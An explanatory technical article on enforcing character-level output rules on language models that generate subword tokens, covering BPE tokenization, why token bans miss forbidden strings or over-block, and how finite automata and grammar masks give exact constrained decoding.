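# Enforcing character-level output rules on language models that write in subword tokens

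## Background: characters, tokens and rules about output

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who deploy these models often set rules for the output, for example that a certain password must never appear, or that every reply must begin with an opening brace so that another program can read it. They state these rules in terms of characters, because characters are what a reader or a program receives. The model, however, works in tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a chunk of one or more characters, and many different token sequences can produce the same text.

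A character rule is therefore easy to confuse with a token ban. A character rule restricts the characters of the output, for example by forbidding a string, while a token ban restricts token numbers or fixed sequences of them. Software can easily apply a token ban, but a ban meant to enforce a character rule may let the forbidden text through in other tokens, and it may block text the rule allows.

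### How a model generates text

A language model generates text one token at a time. The model takes in the tokens so far, including the prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Generation stops at a special end token or a length limit. A decoder looks up the characters for each token number and joins them into text.

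Tokens need not coincide with words. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "Hello, world" consists of three tokens with the numbers 15496, 11 and 995, and the space before "world" belongs to the last of them. Once the decoder has joined the tokens, nothing in the text shows where one ended and the next began. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, spell out what this means for probabilities. The probability of a token sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, but the probability of a text is a sum:

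p(text) = sum of p(sequence) over all token sequences that decode to the text

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so every token remains possible at every step unless the software rules it out. The software can do this with a mask, the set of tokens given zero probability at one step. In practice, it sets the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which then distributes all the probability among the remaining tokens.

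### Byte-pair encoding and a toy tokenizer

An encoder does the opposite of the decoder and cuts text into tokens. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage published BPE in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation systems could handle words outside their vocabulary. Their procedure splits a body of text into characters, counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and then repeats the counting and merging. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary and one rule to an ordered list. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them.

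One example is a toy tokenizer with four single-letter tokens (a, b, c and s) and five merge rules, which bring the vocabulary to nine tokens. The table shows how the rules apply to the texts "cab" and "bcab".

| Step | "cab" | "bcab" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | c, a, b | b, c, a, b |
| Rule 1: a + b gives ab | c, ab | b, c, ab |
| Rule 2: b + c gives bc | no change | bc, ab |
| Rule 3: c + ab gives cab | cab | no change |
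| Rule 4: c + a gives ca | no change | no change |
| Rule 5: ab + s gives abs | no change | no change |

So "cab" becomes the single token [cab], while "bcab" becomes [bc, ab], even though it contains the letters "cab". Rule 2 is applied before rule 3, so the c has already been merged with the b on its left when rule 3 is applied. The same letters can thus fall into different tokens depending on their neighbours. BPE also does not necessarily choose the longest token that fits at each point. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits "Thing" into T and hing although it also has the tokens Th and ing.

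Unlike the toy tokenizer, many real ones start from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters. An English letter takes one byte in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on computers, but an emoji can take four, so a token may end partway through an emoji. In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove that a tokenizer whose vocabulary includes such tokens can always produce invalid UTF-8, and that decoding token by token gives different results from decoding the whole sequence at once. Software that checks a character rule while the model is still writing may therefore have only part of a character to check.

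Models learn to avoid broken characters, but slowly. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 355 million parameters on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its overall prediction quality levelled off after 2.1 billion training tokens, but its UTF-8 validity did so only after 4.2 billion, and rare characters remained harder than common ones.

### Canonical and noncanonical tokenizations

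A tokenization of a text is any sequence of tokens that produces the text when joined. The one the tokenizer itself produces is canonical, and all others are noncanonical. For "cab", the canonical tokenization is [cab], and the noncanonical ones are [c, ab], [ca, b] and [c, a, b]. The term "canonical" goes back at least to *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018), where the canonical segmentation of "exoskeleton" is ex, os, kel and eton, but a model could also produce the word letter by letter.

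Encoding a text and then decoding the result always gives the text back, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can give a different sequence. For example, [c, ab] decodes to "cab", which encodes to [cab]. A program can therefore test whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it, encoding the result, and comparing the two sequences. For BPE, Vieira and colleagues prove in their paper on canonical encodings that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical. In the toy tokenizer, the pair [b, cab] is not canonical because "bcab" encodes to [bc, ab]. A program can thus check one new pair at each step of generation.

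The shortcut is exact only for pure BPE. Most tokenizers first cut the text into chunks at spaces and punctuation, and merges never cross from one chunk to the next. So in GPT-2, two newline tokens in a row can be canonical when more text follows and noncanonical when the text ends there.

Ordinary training uses only canonical tokenizations, because the tokenizer prepares all of the training text, though some developers deliberately train on random splits as well. As expected, models mostly write canonical sequences too. However, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when several models generated text freely, the share of canonical outputs fell as the outputs grew longer. A large majority of the noncanonical outputs were not English, and many were code or text in other scripts. But given the English text " tongueless", Google's Gemma model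 assigns a probability of about 0.52 to the noncanonical split into " tongue" and "less", and about 0.47 to the canonical split into three tokens. Enforcing a rule without exception therefore requires handling noncanonical output, even though it is unusual.

### Counting the tokenizations of a text

The number of tokenizations follows from a short recurrence. Let T(i) be the number of ways to tokenize the first i characters of a text. The empty text has exactly one tokenization, the empty sequence, so T(0) = 1. For a longer prefix, consider its last token. That token has to match the end of the prefix, and what remains in front of it is a shorter prefix with a known count. Writing |t| for the length of a token t, this gives:

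T(i) = sum of T(i − |t|) over all tokens t that can end the first i characters

In the toy tokenizer, "bcab" has six tokenizations, one of which is canonical. The prefix "b" has one tokenization. "bc" has two, because it can end in c or be the single token bc. "bca" has three, because it can end in a, which leaves the two tokenizations of "bc", or in ca, which leaves the one tokenization of "b". The full text can end in b, ab or cab, which leaves "bca", "bc" or "b", so the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

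Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *PBoS*, used a weighted form of this recurrence to build numerical representations of unfamiliar words from their parts. With a weight of one for every token and zero for every other substring, the recurrence counts tokenizations. They also state the upper limit, which is 2^(n−1) tokenizations for a text of n characters. A text reaches this limit if every substring is a token, because each of the n − 1 gaps between characters may or may not hold a boundary. The text "cab" reaches it, with 2^2 = 4 tokenizations, but "bcab" has fewer than 2^3 = 8 because neither "bca" nor "bcab" is a token.

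Real vocabularies contain far fewer than all possible substrings, but the number of tokenizations still grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh and colleagues calculated that the abstract of their paper has more than 10^267 tokenizations under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. A graph can represent them all compactly. Its nodes are positions in the text, its edges are the tokens that fit between two positions, and each path from beginning to end is one tokenization. Counting the paths takes time proportional to the number of edges. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, count in the same way, but from the other end of a token, and use the counts to choose a split at random, with every possible split equally likely.

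Banning a string by listing every token sequence that spells it therefore works for short strings at best. A string of 20 letters can have up to 524,288 tokenizations, while the recurrence requires checking only 210 substrings.

### Forbidden strings, required formats and who needs them

*MulDimIF* (2025), a framework for testing how well models follow instructions, separates constraints on content, such as keywords and punctuation, from constraints on format, such as output in JSON or XML that a later program has to process. Enforcement depends on a slightly different distinction, between forbidden strings and required formats. If the rule is "never output cab", the output is acceptable until that string appears, and no continuation can repair it afterwards. If the rule is "begin with cab", the partial output "ca" does not satisfy the rule yet but could do so with more text. Software that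 enforces a format must therefore determine which partial texts still have a valid completion and stop the model from ending too early.

Rules of both sorts are common in practice. According to *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompt templates in real applications, exclusions make up nearly half of the constraints developers write. Many of these concern meaning, such as instructions not to make unsupported claims, and cannot be expressed as rules about characters. Others are technical restrictions for database queries and calls to other programs, where one misplaced character can make the output useless. A developer may need to keep an access key, a confidential name or a list of banned words out of the output. An agent has to write each tool call in a form the tool accepts. Serving software also looks for stop markers, strings that end generation when they appear, and if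 it misses one, the model keeps writing.

### Where a rule can act

A system can enforce an output rule by instructing the model, masking tokens at each generation step, backtracking, or filtering the finished text.

Instructing the model in plain language to avoid "cab" requires no special software, but it leaves every token sequence possible. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, including avoiding a letter and excluding a word, and checked the answers with fixed programs. Answers to prompts with a single constraint complied about 71% of the time. With eight constraints, the models met any given one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 though no longer OpenAI's newest model, dropped below a 50% success rate at seven constraints. Most of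 the constraints were not character rules, and the models followed constraints on wording better than constraints on structure. The averages therefore probably understate how well models avoid a single word, but they are still far from 100%.

A mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the software picks the next token, so those tokens cannot appear. A mask that is the same at every step amounts to a token ban. An exact mask for a character rule must depend on the characters already written.

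In backtracking, software checks the decoded text as the model writes. When the forbidden string appears, the software returns to the start of that string and samples again, usually after masking the token that led to it. If the string begins in the middle of a token, as "cab" does in [bc, ab], the software has to discard the whole token, including the harmless b.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared these three approaches on the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. The test used 194 Italian cards, and inflected and derived forms of the forbidden words counted as violations. With no rule, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, complied on 34.0% of cards. An instruction raised this to 91.2%, backtracking to 96.4% and a fixed mask to 98.5%. Almost all the remaining failures under backtracking and the mask were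 descriptions that revealed the target word itself, which was not on the forbidden list. This helps to explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, when allowed to reason first, did better with the instruction (97.4%) than with the mask (92.3%).

The mask sometimes blocked words that would have been fine in context, which these percentages do not measure. This happened because it removed every token that was a prefix of a forbidden stem, as well as every token that began with one. The same test applied to "cab" in the toy tokenizer would remove c, ca and cab, and no output could then begin with the letter c. Candussio and colleagues introduced backtracking, which compares complete words, for this reason.

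A filter on finished text searches the decoded characters for forbidden strings. It is the simplest check to get right because it finds a string whatever tokens produced it. However, the model has by then used the computation needed to generate the whole output, and the software can only edit that output, withhold it or request another. If one draft in ten complies with the rule, getting an acceptable one takes ten drafts on average.

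## A worked example: how banned tokens miss a banned string

The toy tokenizer has only nine tokens (a, b, c, s, ab, bc, ca, cab and abs), so a token ban can be tested completely by hand. Suppose a developer wants to enforce the rule "never output cab" but their software accepts only token bans. The obvious approach is to look up how the tokenizer encodes "cab", ban that, and widen the ban if the string still appears.

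### Three bans on "cab"

The encoder turns "cab" into the single token cab, so the developer first bans that token. The model can still write "cab" using any of its three noncanonical tokenizations, [ca, b], [c, ab] or [c, a, b]. In this kind of failure, called an alternative tokenization, the tokens begin and end where the forbidden string does but divide it differently.

Next, the developer bans all four tokenizations as sequences. The software checks the most recent tokens and masks any token that would complete a listed sequence, such as ab after c. But the model can still write "bcab" as [bc, ab], because the list bans ab after c, not after bc. This is the canonical tokenization of "bcab", so it is also the sequence a model would have learned from any training text containing those letters. The model can also write "cabs" as [c, abs], which doesn't use the token ab. That sequence is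 noncanonical, since the encoder turns "cabs" into [cab, s]. Both [bc, ab] and [c, abs] contain boundary-spanning matches, in which the forbidden string starts or ends in the middle of a token.

A more drastic ban removes every token that occurs in any of the four tokenizations. The banned tokens are a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, which leaves s, bc and abs. Of the 64 possible three-letter texts in the toy alphabet, the model can now write only "sss", "sbc", "bcs" and "abs". Only "cab" breaks the rule, so the ban also blocks 59 texts that the rule allows, which is called over-blocking. The model can still write the forbidden string, because [bc, abs] spells "bcabs". This sequence is canonical too, because rule 5 joins the s to the ab of [bc, ab].

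### Why listing the tokenizations cannot suffice

All three bans started from the tokenizations of "cab" as a text on its own. Inside a longer output, the string has neighbours, and its first and last letters can share tokens with them. A complete list must therefore include every token sequence in which "cab" starts somewhere in the first token and ends somewhere in the last. The toy tokenizer has 11 of these:

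- cab alone (1 sequence)
- ca, followed by b or bc (2 sequences)
- c or bc, followed by ab or abs (4 sequences)
- c or bc, followed by a, followed by b or bc (4 sequences)

Only four of the 11 are tokenizations of "cab". The table shows how many of the 11 each ban still allows and how many of the 63 harmless three-letter texts it blocks.

| Token ban | Sequences left open (of 11) | Harmless texts blocked (of 63) |
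|---|---|---|
| The token cab | 10 | 0 |
| The four tokenizations of "cab" | 7 | 0 |
| All six tokens in those tokenizations | 1 | 59 |
| Every token containing the letter c | 0 | 36 |

The last ban has no leaks, but it works by making the letter c impossible to write. Any fixed set of banned tokens without leaks has a similar drawback. To stop [c, a, b], the set must include at least one of the tokens c, a and b, and the model can then write that letter only as part of a longer token, if at all. For the same reason, in any vocabulary with a token for every byte, a fixed ban without leaks must include at least one of the forbidden string's single-byte tokens.

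Banning all 11 sequences, by contrast, would stop "cab" without blocking anything harmless, as long as the model writes the whole text. With a real vocabulary, the length of the list becomes a problem. Vieira and colleagues count 78 tokenizations of "Hello, world" under GPT-2's vocabulary. For "Hello, worl", one letter shorter, they count 36,608 token sequences if the last token may run past the end of the string. Sequences whose first token starts before the string would add to that number. An exact mask uses only the characters written so far, so it doesn't need such a list.

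Tokens can also span more than one part of a required format. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a format that requires "foo" one or more times and then "d". If the vocabulary contains the token `food`, it covers both the last "foo" and the "d". In program code, a token such as `x="` covers a variable name, an operator and the start of a quotation. Software that checks a format part by part would have to reject such tokens, although the text they produce is valid.

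### When the string begins in the prompt

Suppose the prompt ends in "c" and the model's first token is ab. If the output continues the prompt directly, as when a model completes a line of code or a reply the developer has begun, the reader sees "cab". A filter that searches only the output finds "ab" and misses this prompt-to-output match. Even the complete list of 11 sequences fails if the software starts its record of recent tokens at the first generated one. This output is also quite natural for the model when the prompt ends in "bc", because [bc, ab] is canonical.

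To fix this, the check should include the end of the prompt. For a forbidden string of n characters, the last n − 1 characters of the prompt are enough, so "cab" needs two. The check should count only matches that end in the output. Otherwise, a prompt ending in "cab" would trigger it before the model had written anything.

A match that starts in the prompt and ends in the output breaks the rule only if the rule covers the joined text. A rule that covers the output alone allows "ab" after any prompt. The developer has to decide which rule is meant, because the tokens don't determine it.

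### Spaces, capitals and split characters

The same word can appear with a leading space, a capital letter or a punctuation mark attached. In a real vocabulary, unlike the toy tokenizer's, each variant may have its own token or its own split into several tokens.

In March 2023 a member of OpenAI's developer forum, AI.Dev, in *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, tested this with a joke about a tomato. The logit bias setting adds a number to a token's score before the softmax, and −100 is meant to work as a ban. With the token "red" banned, the joke was still about why the tomato turned red, because "red" after a space is a different token. When AI.Dev banned the token with the space instead, the model wrote "bright-red". When AI.Dev also banned the token "-red", the model wrote "bright pink".

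The software always picked the most probable token, and the only change between the last two runs was the ban on "-red". The model had therefore very probably used the "-red" token to write "bright-red", which makes this a boundary-spanning match. The last run does not show that the ban was complete, because the token "red" without a space was available again.

Capitalization adds to the forms of a word that a ban must cover. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an early post from the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, lists three single tokens for "suddenly": one with a leading space, one with a capital letter and one with both. The lower-case form without a space takes more than one token. In another example, Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France and strongly reduced the score of the token " Paris". The model answered " paris", which it formed from the tokens "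 par" and "is".

Neighbouring punctuation can also change how a word is split into tokens. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, trained an English-to-Czech translation model to avoid words listed with the input. In the list, "útvarového" was split into two tokens. The model still wrote the word after an opening quotation mark, where it was split into four tokens: ú, t, var and ového.

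Token numbers also differ between tokenizers. In the forum thread *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a developer tried to ban "assume" using token numbers from an older vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model used a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, in which those numbers stood for other tokens.

Outside the Latin alphabet, a single character may take several tokens. Firestone and colleagues show this for the Devanagari letter अ, which consists of the three bytes E0, A4 and 85. The tokenizer in AI.Dev's test puts the first two bytes into one token and the third into another. Neither token is a character, so a developer who searches the vocabulary for अ will not find it. The first token also begins other Devanagari letters, such as ग and ळ, so banning it would affect them too. Software that decodes each token separately gets replacement characters, which stand in for invalid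 bytes, and never finds अ in the text.

Some vocabularies contain the same character twice. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models rarely or never see in training, the tokenizers of the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families include a token for every byte, even though many bytes already have an ordinary character token. The encoder never uses the duplicates, but the decoder accepts them. If the toy tokenizer had such duplicates for a, b and c, "cab" would have 13 tokenizations instead of four: eight in single letters, two each for [ca, b] and [c, ab], and one for the single token [cab].

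### Over-blocking in real vocabularies

A developer may try to block a word that takes several tokens by banning its first token. For words that players wanted to keep out of their stories, Latitude instead lowered the first token's probability, and acknowledged that this could also suppress acceptable words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which it splits into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, the quality of a model's stories fell to 28 out of 100.

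Banning the last token is no safer. "Assume" with a capital and "presume" end in the same token in the vocabulary discussed in the forum thread, so banning that token affects both words. OpenAI's help page now warns that a bias on part of a word can affect other words containing the same token.

In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, one card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. Their software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles and unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width"). On average, the software masked 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card, or about 0.2%, but that share understates the damage when the masked tokens are among the most common in the language.

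### Tokenization gaps and specification gaps

A ban has a tokenization gap when the text contains the forbidden string but the ban misses it because of how tokens divide the text. In a specification gap, the text defeats the purpose of the rule without containing the string, so the failure would remain even if the software matched characters perfectly. If a search for the exact string finds it in the decoded text, including the end of the prompt if the rule covers it, the ban has a tokenization gap.

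Alternative tokenizations, boundary-spanning matches and prompt-to-output matches are all tokenization gaps. Surface variants can be either tokenization gaps or specification gaps. Missing the token " red" is a tokenization gap because the token contains the string "red". Missing "Red" is a specification gap if the rule is case-sensitive, because "Red" does not contain that string, but a tokenization gap if the rule ignores case. Over-blocking can also come from the tokens, as with "catatonic", or from the rule itself, since even a perfectly enforced rule against "cab" would forbid "cabin" and "vocabulary".

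Misspellings, synonyms and look-alike letters are specification gaps. A Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin one but has different bytes, so a word spelled with it is a different string. In a soup example on OpenAI's help page, a model with "pot" suppressed might suggest a "saucepan". In AI.Dev's thread, another developer banned " sorry" to get rid of a refusal that began "I'm sorry", but the model still refused, beginning with "I'm afraid". In an experiment in *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a model that could no longer write "snail" wrote "snai".

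Specification gaps are common in inflected languages. Jon and colleagues found that their translation model avoided 91% of the listed words in the exact form given. When they reduced words to their dictionary forms, they found another 25% of the listed words in the translations with a different ending or spelling. Training the model on word stems narrowed this gap to 17 percentage points, but more of the listed words then appeared in their exact form, and the translations matched the reference translations less closely. Better token handling cannot close a specification gap, because that requires changing the rule, which is a decision about language.

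### What a hole reveals about a model

A single token sequence that spells the string and passes the ban proves that the ban is incomplete. This kind of analysis does not use a model, so it cannot measure how often a model would write that sequence. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenization of a text usually accounts for almost all of the text's probability, so a sequence such as [c, a, b] should be rare in free generation. However, [bc, ab] and [bc, abs] are canonical and should appear about as often as the model writes "bcab" and "bcabs".

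Even without a ban, noncanonical sequences are more common in some languages than in others. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent each prompt to a model 100 times and looked for identical outputs with different token counts. A small Qwen model wrote the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28. For Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of prompts led one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to produce such pairs. These figures omit alternative splits with the same number of tokens. In longer translations, an older OpenAI model that had split a word noncanonically usually split it the same way when the word recurred, so leaks through alternative tokenizations may cluster.

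These rates do not carry over directly to a model under a ban, because banning the token cab removes the tokenization that held most of the probability of "cab". The model and the prompt determine how much of that probability goes to c and ca, and how much goes to the start of a different word.

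## Formal results: turning a character rule into a token mask

In the toy tokenizer, banning 11 token sequences prevents "cab" without blocking anything harmless, but with a real vocabulary the list grows too long. An exact mask achieves the same result without a long list because it depends only on the longest prefix of the forbidden string that the text ends with. A finite automaton can track this prefix.

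### The automaton and its masks

A finite automaton is a set of states with a rule for moving between them. It reads a text one character at a time, and the current state and the next character determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a text if it is in one of them after the last character. Regular expressions, the patterns many programs use to search text, describe exactly the sets of texts that finite automata can accept.

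The automaton for "never output cab" has four states. It starts in "nothing matched". It is in "c matched" when the text so far ends in "c", and in "ca matched" when the text ends in "ca". Once the text contains "cab", the automaton enters the dead state and cannot leave it. Every state except the dead one is accepting.

| Current state | a | b | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matched | nothing matched | nothing matched | c matched | nothing matched |
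| c matched | ca matched | nothing matched | c matched | nothing matched |
| ca matched | nothing matched | dead | c matched | nothing matched |
| Dead | dead | dead | dead | dead |

A "c" moves the automaton to the state "c matched" even right after "ca", because it may begin a new match. Without this transition, the automaton would miss the forbidden string in "cacab".

The software computes the masks by running every token through the automaton from every state. For each starting state, it masks the tokens that end in the dead state. For example, starting from "c matched", the a of the token ab leads to "ca matched" and the b leads to the dead state. The token abs also reaches the dead state at its b and stays there after the s. Starting from "nothing matched", neither token reaches the dead state, so both are allowed.

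| Token | From "nothing matched" | From "c matched" | From "ca matched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | nothing matched | ca matched | nothing matched |
| b | nothing matched | nothing matched | dead |
| c | c matched | c matched | c matched |
| s | nothing matched | nothing matched | nothing matched |
| ab | nothing matched | dead | nothing matched |
| bc | c matched | c matched | dead |
| ca | ca matched | ca matched | ca matched |
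| cab | dead | dead | dead |
| abs | nothing matched | dead | nothing matched |
| **Mask** | cab | ab, cab, abs | b, bc, cab |

During generation, the software looks up the mask for the current state, picks one of the remaining tokens as usual, and moves to the state the table gives for that token. After bc, the automaton is in "c matched", where the mask blocks ab, so the model cannot write "bcab". It can still use ab wherever the text does not end in "c". The masks block the last token of each of the 11 sequences and leave all 63 harmless three-letter texts possible.

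Forbidding a string of n characters requires n masks, one for each state except the dead one, however many tokenizations the string has. At one bit per token, a mask for Llama 3's 128,256-token vocabulary takes about 16 kilobytes.

The Aho–Corasick automaton, published in 1975, can track a whole list of forbidden strings at once. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect the tags that introduce tool calls. In the paper's measurements, 100 tags totaling 2,000 characters needed only 952 states, because tags that begin with the same characters share states.

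In a real vocabulary, a token may end partway through a character, so the automaton has to run over bytes. Banning the Devanagari letter अ then means forbidding the byte string E0 A4 85. After a token that supplies E0 and A4, the mask removes only the tokens that begin with 85. The model can still complete ग (E0 A4 97), which avoids the over-blocking caused by banning the shared token.

### Why the masks are exact

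The proof uses two properties of the automaton. It is in the dead state exactly when the text so far contains "cab", and running a text through it in pieces leads to the same state as running the whole text at once.

The masks have no leaks, which follows by induction on the number of tokens. Before the first token, the text is empty and the automaton is in the state "nothing matched". Suppose that after k tokens the automaton is in the state that the decoded text leads to, and that this state is not dead. The mask allows only tokens whose characters lead from there to a state that is not dead. After those characters are appended, the automaton is in the state that the whole new text leads to, and the text still does not contain "cab". The argument does not depend on where the token boundaries fall, so it covers alternative tokenizations and matches that span token boundaries.

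The masks also allow every tokenization of every text that the rule permits, as long as the vocabulary can spell the text. After each token, the decoded text is a beginning of the full text, so if the full text does not contain "cab", neither does the decoded part. The automaton therefore never enters the dead state, and the masks remove none of the tokens. The end token is always allowed too, so the model always has at least one token to choose.

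No other masks always prevent the model from completing "cab" and keep all of these tokenizations reachable. Unmasking any of their masked tokens would let the model complete "cab", and masking an extra token would rule out at least one tokenization of a permitted text. However, masks can still distort the probabilities of the permitted texts.

To block a "cab" that starts in the prompt and ends in the output, the software runs the last two characters of the prompt through the automaton before the first output token. If the prompt ends in "c", generation starts in "c matched", and the mask removes the token ab. The software doesn't run the whole prompt, because a prompt that contains "cab" would leave the automaton in the dead state, with every token masked. The induction works as before, but starts from the last two characters of the prompt. If the rule covers only the output, the automaton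 starts in "nothing matched" whatever the prompt.

### The detokenizing transducer

The same method works for any rule that a finite automaton can express. Koo and colleagues generalize it by describing the decoder as a finite-state transducer, an automaton that also writes output as it moves between states. Theirs reads tokens and writes characters. It has a root state, where it starts and ends, and a loop for every token. The loop for cab writes c, then a, then reads the token cab as it writes b and returns to the root. Loops that begin with the same characters can share states. The toy vocabulary needs six states: the root and one for each of the unfinished pieces a, b, c, ab and ca.

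The next step, composition, feeds the transducer's output into the rule's automaton. The result is a single automaton that reads tokens and accepts a sequence exactly when the rule's automaton accepts the decoded text. This automaton is awkward to run because the transducer writes most of a token's characters before it reads the token, so after writing "c" it could be partway through either "ca" or "cab". Determinization, a standard procedure, converts the automaton into an equivalent one with at most one move per token from each state.

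For the ban on "cab", the result without the dead state has three states and 20 moves, one for each entry in the token table that does not lead to the dead state. Eight moves start from "nothing matched" and six from each of the other two states.

Koo and colleagues prove that their transducer reproduces the decoder for any vocabulary, and that the composed automaton accepts a token sequence exactly when the decoded text matches the regular expression. No token sequence decodes to a text that the vocabulary cannot spell. For example, if a rule requires a hexadecimal number but the vocabulary has only the digits 0 to 9, the model can never write the numbers that need letters. A vocabulary with a token for every byte does not have this problem.

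The construction separates the vocabulary from the rule, so a developer can build the transducer once per model and reuse the rule's automaton across models. The developer can also replace the transducer. Koo and colleagues mention an automaton by Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024) that accepts only canonical tokenizations. A transducer based on it would both enforce the character rule and exclude noncanonical output.

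Rules that permit almost everything, such as a ban on a string, are difficult to handle in practice because each state has a move for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues handle such cases with labels that stand for large, precomputed sets of tokens. For a ban, software can also store only the masked tokens and work out the next state from the characters of the chosen token. The toy example has seven masked tokens across all three states.

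### Required formats need a completion check

The automaton for "begin with cab" tracks the same partial matches, but any wrong character leads to the dead state, and only the state after "cab" is accepting. At the start, the allowed tokens are c, ca and cab. After "c" they are a, ab and abs, and after "ca" they are b and bc. Once "cab" is complete, every token is allowed. Until then, the software must also mask the end token, or the model could stop after "ca".

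*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition of an exact mask. The mask allows a token if the text with that token added has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule, and it allows the end token if the text already satisfies the rule.

Avoiding the dead state is not always enough to meet this definition. Suppose a format permits only the outputs "cab" and "bcs", and a developer also bans "cab". If the software checks the two rules separately, the model may begin with "ca", because "ca" is a valid start for the format and does not contain the banned string. The format then requires "b", which the ban rules out. The end token is also masked because the output is incomplete, so the model has no token it can choose.

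The remedy is to build one automaton that tracks both rules, then search backwards from its accepting states to find the live ones. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, call a configuration live if some continuation leads from it to acceptance. Masking every token that leads to a non-live state rules out c and ca at the start, so the model has to begin with b or bc. For a ban alone, every state except the dead one is live, so the check changes nothing.

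A length limit can still cut the model off before it finishes. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) points out that a legal partial output may need more tokens than the limit leaves. The mask can include the limit, as in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), which allows a token only if an accepting state is reachable in the number of tokens that remain. If the rule is "begin with cab" and the limit is one token, this mask permits only cab. *Structural Automata* instead keeps a complete, checked ending in reserve and allows a token that departs from it only if that token has its own checked ending.

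A truncated output is thus a problem for required formats but not for bans, since the guarantee against "cab" holds after every token.

### Grammars and the stack

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count brackets nested to unlimited depth. Program code and general JSON need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that lets a structure contain others of the same kind. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can recognize text that follows such a grammar. It adds a symbol to the top of the stack for every opening bracket and removes one for every closing bracket.

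Koo and colleagues show that their transducer also composes with pushdown automata, and that the result accepts exactly the token sequences whose decoded text fits the grammar. A single token can add or remove several stack symbols. If the vocabulary contains the token `]]`, the model may use it only when at least two lists are open. The mask therefore depends on the stack as well as the state, so the software can no longer store one mask per state. Determinization also fails for some pushdown automata, in which case Koo and colleagues' system reports an error and whoever wrote the grammar has to rewrite it.

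Many formats do not need a stack. A JSON schema describes the required fields and their types. JSON that follows a particular schema usually has limited nesting, and when it does, a regular expression can describe it. A length limit also limits nesting, since an output of at most 100 characters can contain at most 50 matching pairs of brackets.

How a developer writes a grammar affects the amount of computation but not the masks. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts produce identical masks at every step. They also give two grammars that permit every text made of the letters a and b, so neither grammar ever masks those letters. The work per character stays constant with one grammar, but with the other, a parser that records every possible analysis has about 167 million ways to split up the parts of a 1,000-character text, by their formula.

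### Computing grammar masks quickly

The simplest way to obtain a grammar mask is to test every token in the vocabulary against the grammar at every step. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) avoids this for regular expressions by building an index in advance of the tokens that can follow each state of the automaton. The Outlines library is based on this method. When Koo and colleagues tested it, building the index for a JSON object took tens of seconds, while their own construction took a few milliseconds. Each generation step took tens of microseconds with Outlines and a few with their system, both negligible compared with the time a model takes.

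Grammars are harder because parsing normally happens in two stages. A lexer groups characters into terminals, such as names, numbers and operators, and a parser checks the order of the terminals. A model's token may contain part of a terminal or several terminals. The version of Outlines that Koo and colleagues examined did not let a token span more than one terminal, so it blocked valid token sequences.

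*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) moves much of this work to a preparation stage. For each lexer state, its system, DOMINO, sorts the vocabulary into a tree according to the terminals each token would produce. For instance, it groups together all tokens that only continue a number. During generation, the parser discards whole branches at once.

A setting controls how deep the search goes. After "(12", the shallowest search finds further digits, a plus sign and a closing bracket, but only a deeper search finds the token "+1". The shallow search still guarantees legal output, but it blocks some tokens that the grammar allows, which can lower a model's accuracy on the task. With a full search, the model can write every valid output that it could have written without the constraint. Preparation took one to five seconds for most of the tested grammars and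 about 20 seconds for the programming language C.

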